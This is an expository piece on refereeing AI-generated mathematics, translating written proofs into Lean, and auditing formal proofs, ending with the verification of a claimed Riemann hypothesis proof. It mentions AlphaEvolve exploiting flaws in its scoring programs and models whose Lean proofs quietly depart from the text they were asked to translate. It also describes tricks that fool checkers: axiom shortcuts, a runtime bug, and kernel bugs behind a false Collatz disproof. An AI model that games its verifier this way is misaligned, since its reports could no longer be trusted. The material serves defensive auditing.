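At First Proof's figure of a day and a half per solution, refereeing the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release would take roughly 1,100 working days, or about seven weeks for 30 people working every weekday. The true figure would be higher. Many of the papers are longer than 12 pages, and nobody holds solutions to the problems. Thirty people also could not cover all the fields involved, because a specialist in matroids can't take over a backlog in stochastic analysis.

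Experts review famous results first, and a lemma that interests only a few people may wait years for a careful reader. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked this AI proof, "unlike other recent AI proofs". The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and many number theorists wanted to understand why it was true.

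Critics of releasing unchecked proofs object that it leaves the checking to others. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The expert time needed for a careful reading can easily be worth more than that, and the expert is usually unpaid. The company gets credit for the correct proofs while strangers look for the wrong ones. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers of First Proof, which paid its referees, told Scientific American that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

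OpenAI replies that it warned readers and promptly corrects reported errors. Publication also helps the right reader find a paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes recognising one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. An editor might have taken weeks to find and recruit such a reader.

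The reply is persuasive for results that people are eager to read. The sign error in the papers on the Hodge conjecture came to light within a day. The reply is much weaker for the other papers, because a promise to correct reported errors only helps once somebody reads closely enough to find one. Publishers could do more to reduce referees' work. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A page that explains the strategy, identifies the hardest step and gives the source of each borrowed theorem would save every referee the first few hours of work.

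AI developers can also save readers work by withholding proofs that are likely to be wrong. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores in its third batch, in October 2026, to encourage this. The referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a blank answer received 0. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, for example, submitting a proof would raise a system's score on average only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that negative scores make the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

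Of the five systems, ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved the most problems, with nine of the ten. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and MerLean, from another independent team, solved four. Anthropic's system, Siege, solved three, but *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that it declined to answer five, so the referees had only two failed attempts to read from it. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Declining to answer half the problems lowers the number a system can solve, so this approach is unattractive to a company that wants to announce as many results as possible.

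Some proofs are too long for people to referee in the ordinary way. Torres reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Mathematicians accepted the theorem within days because they could check the Lean proof by machine.

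## Translating a written proof into a proof assistant

Before a machine can check a written proof, the proof must be translated into a formal language. AI models now do most of this translation, and the formal proof they produce sometimes differs from the one in the paper.

### A short proof in Lean

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, discuss a small theorem: if x is at least −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative. The polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x ≥ −1, so the product isn't either. In Lean, this argument can look like this:

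```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first line is the statement. The second states the factorisation, which `ring`, a program for routine algebra, proves. The third replaces the polynomial with its factored form. The last applies a Mathlib theorem that the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. It requires a proof that each factor is nonnegative. `sq_nonneg` proves this for the square, and `linarith`, a program for simple inequalities, derives 0 ≤ x + 1 from h.

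Lean converts these four lines into one long expression for the kernel to check. It first runs `ring` and `linarith`, which produce explicit derivations from basic rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. The full expression includes these derivations and records which rule or theorem the proof applies to what. At each application, the kernel checks that the inputs are the ones the rule or theorem requires and works out what the result proves. It then compares the final result with the statement. If a bug in `ring` produced a bad derivation, the kernel would reject it, so nobody has to trust `ring`.

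Suppose the author had typed (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1, so the two can't be equal. `ring` would fail, and Lean would report an error on that line.

### Checking time

The kernel applies a fixed set of rules, so its running time depends mainly on how many steps the proof has and how much calculation they contain. A step that was hard to find takes no longer to check than a routine one of the same size.

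In July 2026 OpenAI's model Sol found a counterexample to a question in algebraic geometry that Alexander Grothendieck asked about 60 years earlier. Kevin Buzzard refused to read the 12-page write-up and asked for a Lean version. He recounts in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he received 1,076 lines four hours later. He checked the statement and compiled the proof on a laptop in less than five minutes. By contrast, the formal proof of Fermat's last theorem has about 13 million lines and takes 5 hours 52 minutes to build on 96 processor cores.

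The number of lines in a formal proof is only a rough guide to how long it takes to compile. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, though it has about six times as many lines. Compiling includes running programs such as `ring`, which may search for a long time before producing a short derivation.

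Formal proofs are usually much longer than written ones. The ratio of formal to written length is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). A reader's comment under that post reports factors of around 1,000 for some theorems about Turing machines, where a written proof can leave out a lot of bookkeeping.

### From a paper to a complete formal proof

A research paper needs the same treatment as the cubic, but most of its concepts may be missing from the library. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe a method that works from the theorem downwards:

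1. State the theorem in Lean, with the word `sorry` where the proof will go. This is a placeholder, which Lean accepts with a warning.
2. List the definitions and earlier results that the theorem and its proof need but Mathlib lacks.
3. Build the missing definitions. For each one, also state the basic facts that later proofs will use, with placeholders for their proofs.
4. State the paper's lemmas and prove the theorem from them. Split any lemma that is too hard to prove in one go.
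5. Replace every remaining placeholder with a proof.

In the cubic example, somebody could replace `by ring` with `sorry`, and Lean would still accept the other lines. One person can then use the factorisation while another proves it. Contributors don't have to understand the whole paper, since Lean checks that the pieces fit together.

The second step often determines how much work the project takes. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture relies on a theorem in number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Within a week of the disproof's announcement in May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean proof of it that assumed this theorem. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a 1.2-million-line Lean proof by Sol that did not assume the theorem.

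Translation also exposes habits that make written proofs hard to check. Papers sometimes cite "the proof of Lemma 3" for something stronger than Lemma 3 states. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, later proofs can use only its statement, so the translator has to state and prove the stronger version. Each time somebody applies a theorem, Lean also requires a proof of every side condition, including those a paper calls trivial.

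But a placeholder can hide a false claim, and anyone who builds on that claim wastes their time. So it is worth testing a lemma on examples before relying on it.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Translating a proof by hand could take well over a year for a single theorem. In July 2019, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn spent a week working out, almost entirely in his head, a proof at the technical core of a plan to rebuild parts of analysis on new foundations called condensed mathematics. The argument had so many interacting parts that he wasn't certain it was right. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) recounts that he challenged the Lean community to check it in December 2020. He wanted to be sure it was correct because, he wrote, it might be his most important theorem to date.

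Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the project, which included about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists. Commelin posted pieces of the proof online, and participants chose the ones that suited their expertise. Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student, spent a week on one lemma. Scholze answered questions throughout.

In May 2021, the group finished the part that Scholze doubted most. It finished the whole theorem on 14 July 2022, 19 months after the challenge, and confirmed that Scholze's proof was correct. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, the finished project had 90,967 lines, with 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions.

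### Fermat's last theorem in eleven days

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, published in 1995, is 129 pages long and relies on a much larger literature. His first version had a gap that he took about a year to repair, with Richard Taylor's help. Since 2024, Buzzard has led a project to formalise a modern version of the proof in Lean, with a five-year grant of £1 million. The goal for those five years was only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

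In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics for the proof and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally suggested priorities. Claude built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

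The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform designed at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, and the proof of each statement may assume the statements below it. Dozens of AI agents could therefore work in parallel, each proving one statement while others proved the ones it depended on, just as the placeholder method lets a dozen mathematicians divide a proof.

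False statements were a danger here too, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a false lemma passed review. Before any proof relied on it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. It is 13 million lines long, but it contains less mathematics than that length suggests, because about 2.5 million lines are generated boilerplate and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of other lines. Anthropic reports that the run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web estimates that these would cost $300,000 at public prices for a comparable model, although Anthropic's own cost was probably lower.

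| Result | Finished | Who formalised it | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholze's theorem | July 2022 | About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists | 19 months | 90,967 |
| A theorem about plasmas | March 2026 | One mathematician with AI agents | 10 days | 10,445 |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | June 2026 | Sol, guided by Alexeev | 3 weeks | 1.2 million |
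| Fermat's last theorem | August 2026 | Dozens of Claude agents | 11 days | 13 million |

The plasma project gives a better idea of what translating a single research paper might cost. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the project took 229 prompts from the mathematician and about $6,300 in AI model fees.

Buzzard had already put the probability that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%, so he learned little about Fermat's last theorem from the Lean proof. But he was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of literature in eleven days. The Lean proof doesn't verify all of that literature. It proves several famous theorems, including Ribet's and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, only in the special cases it needs, so a number theorist who needs Ribet's theorem in general can't rely on the Lean version.

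### When the Lean proof is a different proof

A model that translates a written proof typically writes Lean code with the text as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. Nothing in this process tests whether the Lean proof uses the argument in the text.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a false proof of the cubic inequality. It claims that −1 is a double root of the polynomial and 1 a single root, so that

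x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0, for example, x − 1 is negative. The researchers gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof. The inequality is true and Lean confirms it, but the written proof is still wrong.

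A model may also replace a valid argument. In another test, the written proof first changed to a convenient coordinate system, but the Lean proof skipped this step because a direct calculation was enough.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that a solution to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI describes the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper, but some of the estimates differ between the two. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof, according to OpenAI figures quoted on Simon Willison's blog.

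One of them concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges glued together. Let N be the operator that takes the rate of change in a certain fixed direction, and suppose that the average of F is 0. Then N⁻¹F is the function with average 0 whose rate of change in that direction is F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions, in the same notation, are:

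- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K depend on m but not on F. The paper needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in the answer, and the Lean version needs five.

The Lean proof needs one more derivative because of an auxiliary result it relies on. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If r derivatives are under control, the wave for k has size at most a constant times |k|⁻ʳ. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to |k|ᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by up to a constant times |k|. With r = m + 4, the bound becomes a constant times |k|⁻³, and the sum over all k is finite because 3 is greater than 2, the number of dimensions. The auxiliary result in the Lean proof uses |k|⁻⁴, which requires r = m + 5.

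The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's because it assumes more about F, but it is still enough to prove the blow-up theorem. This difference doesn't mean the paper's four-derivative estimate is wrong, and the calculation with |k|⁻³ supports it. But that support comes from reading the argument, since the four-derivative estimate has not been checked in Lean.

In a second example, a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof splits an integral differently from the paper's proof and uses other inequalities. The resulting bound contains an extra quantity, and the paper's bound can't simply be recovered from it.

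A reader who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up needs to check only the Lean statement. Stanford's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the same argument about Fermat's last theorem. A reader who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another paper, or learn the method from the text, also has to check the written lemmas.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, and they take no position on whether it is correct. They are right about the individual lemmas, but the Lean proof may still be some evidence for the paper as a whole, because a model that follows a text closely would probably get stuck at a fatal error unless it found a way around it. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two proofs agree, and two detailed examples aren't enough to establish that.

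### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial p, the author defines n* as the least natural number n for which

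p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n* exists.

Lean may accept a translation even when n*, the least n for which the equation p = 0 has no solution, doesn't exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no n*. But Lean's usual function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets n* = 0 and r = 1, `ring` proves the identity, and the code compiles.

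To avoid this, a translator would have to find out whether n* exists. Even a machine that solved the halting problem would not always make this possible. For any particular n, the machine could tell whether the equation has a solution by determining whether a search for one ever stops. But a translator using it to check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on would never finish if every n had a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works for all polynomials either, if k is at least 9. Definitions with more layers of "for all" and "there exists" make the problem harder without limit.

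The argument assumes that a trustworthy translator must always either translate a text faithfully or correctly judge it untranslatable, and that a text about a nonexistent number is untranslatable. The result doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", or to one that turns the hidden assumption into a separate lemma, "n* exists", and leaves a placeholder for its proof. Adding the lemma seems faithful to the text, and is roughly what a good referee does by asking the author why n* exists.

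The result therefore implies very little for ordinary papers. It rules out a single program that resolves every ambiguity, but it doesn't make any particular paper untranslatable, and human translators face the same limit. An author who defines a number as the least one with some property normally proves that such a number exists, and if that proof is missing, the checker has found a gap in the paper.

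Practical failures are a better reason for caution. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project mainly used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He found no accurately formalised statements.

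### Keeping the two proofs together

In the cubic example, stating the claimed factorisation as a separate Lean lemma that the model wasn't allowed to change would have exposed the error. The factorisation is false, so the model couldn't have proved the lemma or quietly corrected it.

Translating a research paper means stating each lemma in Lean under its own name, such as `lemma_8_6`, and having someone compare it with the text before the model starts on the proofs. If the model can prove only a different version of a lemma, such as one with five derivatives, that version should get a different name. The authors can then look for a proof of the original, or change the paper if its later steps still work with the new version.

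The proof of the main theorem should also use these lemmas. Otherwise the model could prove them all and then prove the theorem a different way, leaving the paper's argument that the theorem follows from the lemmas unchecked. A model may still prove an individual lemma in its own way, but this matters less because the lemma is then known to be true.

Readers also need a way to find the code that matches the text. Slides from the Topos Institute (2022) describe how the Liquid Tensor Experiment used blueprint software, written by Patrick Massot, to link the written text to the Lean code and track progress on a dependency graph. The same links let a reader of the finished paper compare a lemma with its formal version.

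AI models can help compare a written proof with its Lean translation. GPT-6 Astra Ultra identified each of the two Navier-Stokes mismatches in under four minutes. But the researchers had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show how well it would search a whole paper. They also had to confirm its answers by reading both proofs, work they call delicate and very time-consuming. Having a model translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid this work, because somebody has to check the new translation too.

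A translated proof should come with a list of what was not translated, including any lemma proved in Lean only in a weaker form or a special case. Anthropic's release of the Fermat proof includes a file that records how strong a version of each named theorem was proved. A similar file for the Navier-Stokes paper would note that the Lean version of the estimate in Lemma 8.6 needs a fifth derivative.

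## Auditing a machine-checked proof

A file of Lean code is not yet a machine-checked proof. Somebody has to run the code and make sure that it proves the right theorem without exploiting a loophole. On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard set out four questions on Xena for anyone who reads that a proof "is checked in Lean":

- Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
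- Does the code prove that statement?
- Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A reader who knows the subject must judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but software can check the rest. Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done all the tests for many of OpenAI's October results, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks for malicious proofs, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, than for honest proofs that may contain mistakes. As a precaution, it counts every unreviewed AI-written proof as malicious. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in its scoring programs without being asked, and Lean is the scoring program for an AI system that writes Lean proofs.

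### Compiling the code

Compiling a Lean project can run programs contained in the author's files, as well as tactics such as `ring`. Buzzard points out that AI-generated code could in theory delete all your files, so he compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine.

His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

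The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds an easily forgotten check that the build includes the file with the main theorem. A project can compile without errors because Lean never opened that file.

A successful compilation is enough only for an honest proof, because a trick can compile too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a proved theorem. The lines exploit a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. The function belongs to Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs rely on while they run, and not to the kernel. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

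### Placeholders and axioms

Code can compile and still assume what it is supposed to prove. After importing Mathlib, Lean accepts these two lines without a warning:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The first line adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, and the second cites it. The command `#print axioms solved` lists every axiom the proof depends on, including `shortcut`. If a proof depends on the placeholder `sorry`, the list contains `sorryAx`. Searching the files for "sorry" is a useful extra check, but the command also covers all the theorems the proof cites, directly or indirectly, whichever files they are in.

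Most proofs that use Mathlib depend on some or all of Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal. For example, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" count as the same statement.
- `Quot.sound`: if you group objects by a relation, related objects give the same result. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 13 become the same hour.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, you may pick one, even without a rule for finding it. In Lean, this axiom also leads to the principle that every statement is either true or false.

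Ordinary mathematics uses all three of Lean's standard axioms freely, so an auditor checks the list of axioms a proof depends on for any others. The list can change between Lean versions even if the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer version finds a different proof of a basic fact. It therefore helps to publish the Lean version along with the list.

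The same article applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the website's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove. In this small sample, the proofs were much more reliable than the descriptions of them.

### Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement

The last line of a project may be `theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, but what the theorem means depends on how the project defines `RiemannHypothesis`. One file among thousands could give that name a second definition, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and the last line would look the same. The proof would compile and use no suspicious axioms.

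Lean launched Comparator in June 2026 to catch this. The auditor writes a challenge file that states the theorem, has `sorry` in place of the proof, and imports only trusted code. The prover supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool then does the following:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox.
2. It exports the results as data. The export contains definitions, theorems and proofs, and a checker can read it without running any of the prover's programs.
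3. It confirms that the theorem is the same in both exports, and so is every definition that its statement uses, directly or indirectly.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms that the auditor has allowed.
5. It passes the exported solution to Lean's kernel and, if the auditor wishes, to a second kernel.

The auditor must not compile the solution outside the sandbox before running the comparison. A malicious solution could alter the challenge file when compiled, and the comparison would then succeed for the wrong theorem.

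Comparator can't fully check a challenge that leaves part of the answer open. Suppose the auditor asks for a statement A and a proof that A is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting A to be "true" or "false". A prover could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as A, which would make the equivalence trivial. Comparator would accept this, so a person or another program must also check the answer.

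### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A kernel is a program and can have bugs, so a faulty one can accept a false proof that passes every other check. Auditors therefore run the exported proof through several kernels written by different programmers, hoping that no two have the same bug. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main independent kernel.

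de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. The bug in Lean's kernel concerned definitions of data types that are nested inside other data types. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a helper type. If the data never used a certain parameter, the parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel didn't check the expression that had been supplied for it. A meaningless expression in that place could lead to a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Everything follows from `False`, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture too.

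Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the old version wrongly accepted it because of a different bug. When an expression extracted one component from a compound object, nanoda didn't verify the name of the object's type. That bug was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so the current version would have caught the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

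On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour later. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because Lean checks the kind of expression involved before it passes a definition to the kernel. The false proof avoided this check by using a program to send the definition straight to the kernel.

A third kernel might not have helped. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's own kernel, because its code for these definitions is a translation of the original. An auditor gains most from independently written kernels, and has to keep all of them up to date.

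### How much belongs in a kernel?

Two days after the report, Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, argued on his blog Machine Logic that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few basic rules and derive nested data types and recursive functions from them. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem, because the small kernel still checks every step. In Lean, the rules for nested data types are part of the kernel, so a mistake in them can allow a false theorem to be accepted.

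Paulson also objected to storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Stored proofs take a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Isabelle doesn't need stored proofs, because only its kernel can create an object of the type "theorem".

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, defends stored proofs in the postmortem, though he doesn't name Paulson. A malicious author can alter compiled files or the computer's memory, so a kernel must be able to check the proof in a separate process that the author's code can't reach, which requires a stored proof. De Moura also points out that the false disproof needed two different bugs in two programs.

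New evidence soon weakened Paulson's point about independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and found several. The second kernel, Nanoda, caught all of them, as intended, although these bugs came from a deliberate search and were not errors in real mathematics.

Paulson's argument about size is stronger. Breitner thinks the worries about nested data types are exaggerated because the theory behind these types always seemed plausible, but agrees that the code involves messy bookkeeping where mistakes are more likely. That is a reason to keep such code out of a kernel where possible. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's rules, which also makes it easier for others to write independent checkers.

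### Kernels that come with a proof

Lean's developers also responded with kernels that have been proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces two, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In Lean, a statement is a type and its proofs are members of that type. The model turns each type into a set and each proof into a member of that set. `False` becomes the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. A programming mistake like the one behind the Collatz disproof would have made this theorem unprovable.

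The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still change the verdict. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas, a verification tool, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same bugs as Lean's.

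Neither kernel is slow. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. The command also runs a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

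Several things still have to be trusted:

- Set theory. The proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent.
- The official kernel, to some extent, because it checked the proof about con-leche. But a bug there would matter only if that proof happened to exploit it and con-leche also had a flaw that let a false theorem through.
- Compilers, runtimes and operating systems. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a test of a verified compression program with automatically generated inputs uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the program's proof didn't cover.
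- Hardware. A faulty chip could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, so it helps to repeat the checks on different machines.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner on translating between set theory and type theory, the kind of logic that Lean uses. Translating type theory into set theory requires slightly more than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. The extra axioms are for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist.

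Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is, but this does not guarantee that the two systems prove the same theorems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that they do prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be expressed as such a statement, so a Lean proof of it would mean that a proof in that set theory also exists.

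### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

All of these tools were available when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, on 20 November 2026. There was no readable paper to referee. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof's 17 million lines fill 175,187 files and contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code the same day and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. According to Torres, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon compiled it next. By the following day, dozens of people had compiled it and gotten the same exported proof.

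Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies and found no differences. A doctored copy could have changed the definition of the zeta function. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms, and volunteers who searched the text found no placeholders.

The theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described their formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have shaped it to fit the proof.

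The formal statement is that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are well-understood exceptions, since zeta is 0 at all of them. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first version of the statement omitted the condition s ≠ 1 until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false for a trivial reason. The value is about −0.977, so the condition is harmless but unnecessary.

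Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement. Five kernels had accepted the proof by the morning of 22 November.

| Kernel | Language | What it checked | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Every file, one by one | Not stated |
| nanoda | Rust | The exported proof | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
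| lean4lean | Lean | Every file, one by one | Not stated |
| con-leche | Lean | The exported proof | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | The exported proof | Not stated |

Independent kernels were especially valuable here for two reasons. The proof was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-slicing bug Ilunga described, but nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime. Like the Collatz disproof, some of the code also skips the checks that Lean normally makes before it passes a proof to the kernel. Skipping them is legitimate and can save time, but it leaves the kernels as the only safeguard.

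Some runs ended without a verdict. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without checking the proof because they didn't support one data type it uses. A newer version of con-leche did support it. A checker that stops early has neither accepted nor rejected the proof, so an auditor has to read the checker's messages carefully.

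The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Repeating the check with Comparator requires about 100 gigabytes of memory, but doesn't require compiling the 17 million lines. Con-leche needs about half as much memory.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. The joint statement, which the nonprofit that develops Lean endorsed, certified that the Riemann hypothesis had been correctly stated and proved.

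At that point, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the exported proof from beginning to end, and Comparator's final stage was still running. These slow runs would have repeated work that other kernels had already completed, so it was reasonable to certify the theorem without waiting for them.

A shorter proof soon made the full audit possible. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator's strictest mode accepted it the next day after five hours, and that all six kernels agreed. Rubinstein's computers at the University of Waterloo don't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

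### What was certified for the generalised hypothesis

Alpöge's release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are variants of the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, in which each term 1/nˢ is multiplied by a weight that depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number. If that number is 4, for example, one such function is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The proof doesn't cover broader families of L-functions, though mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for those too.

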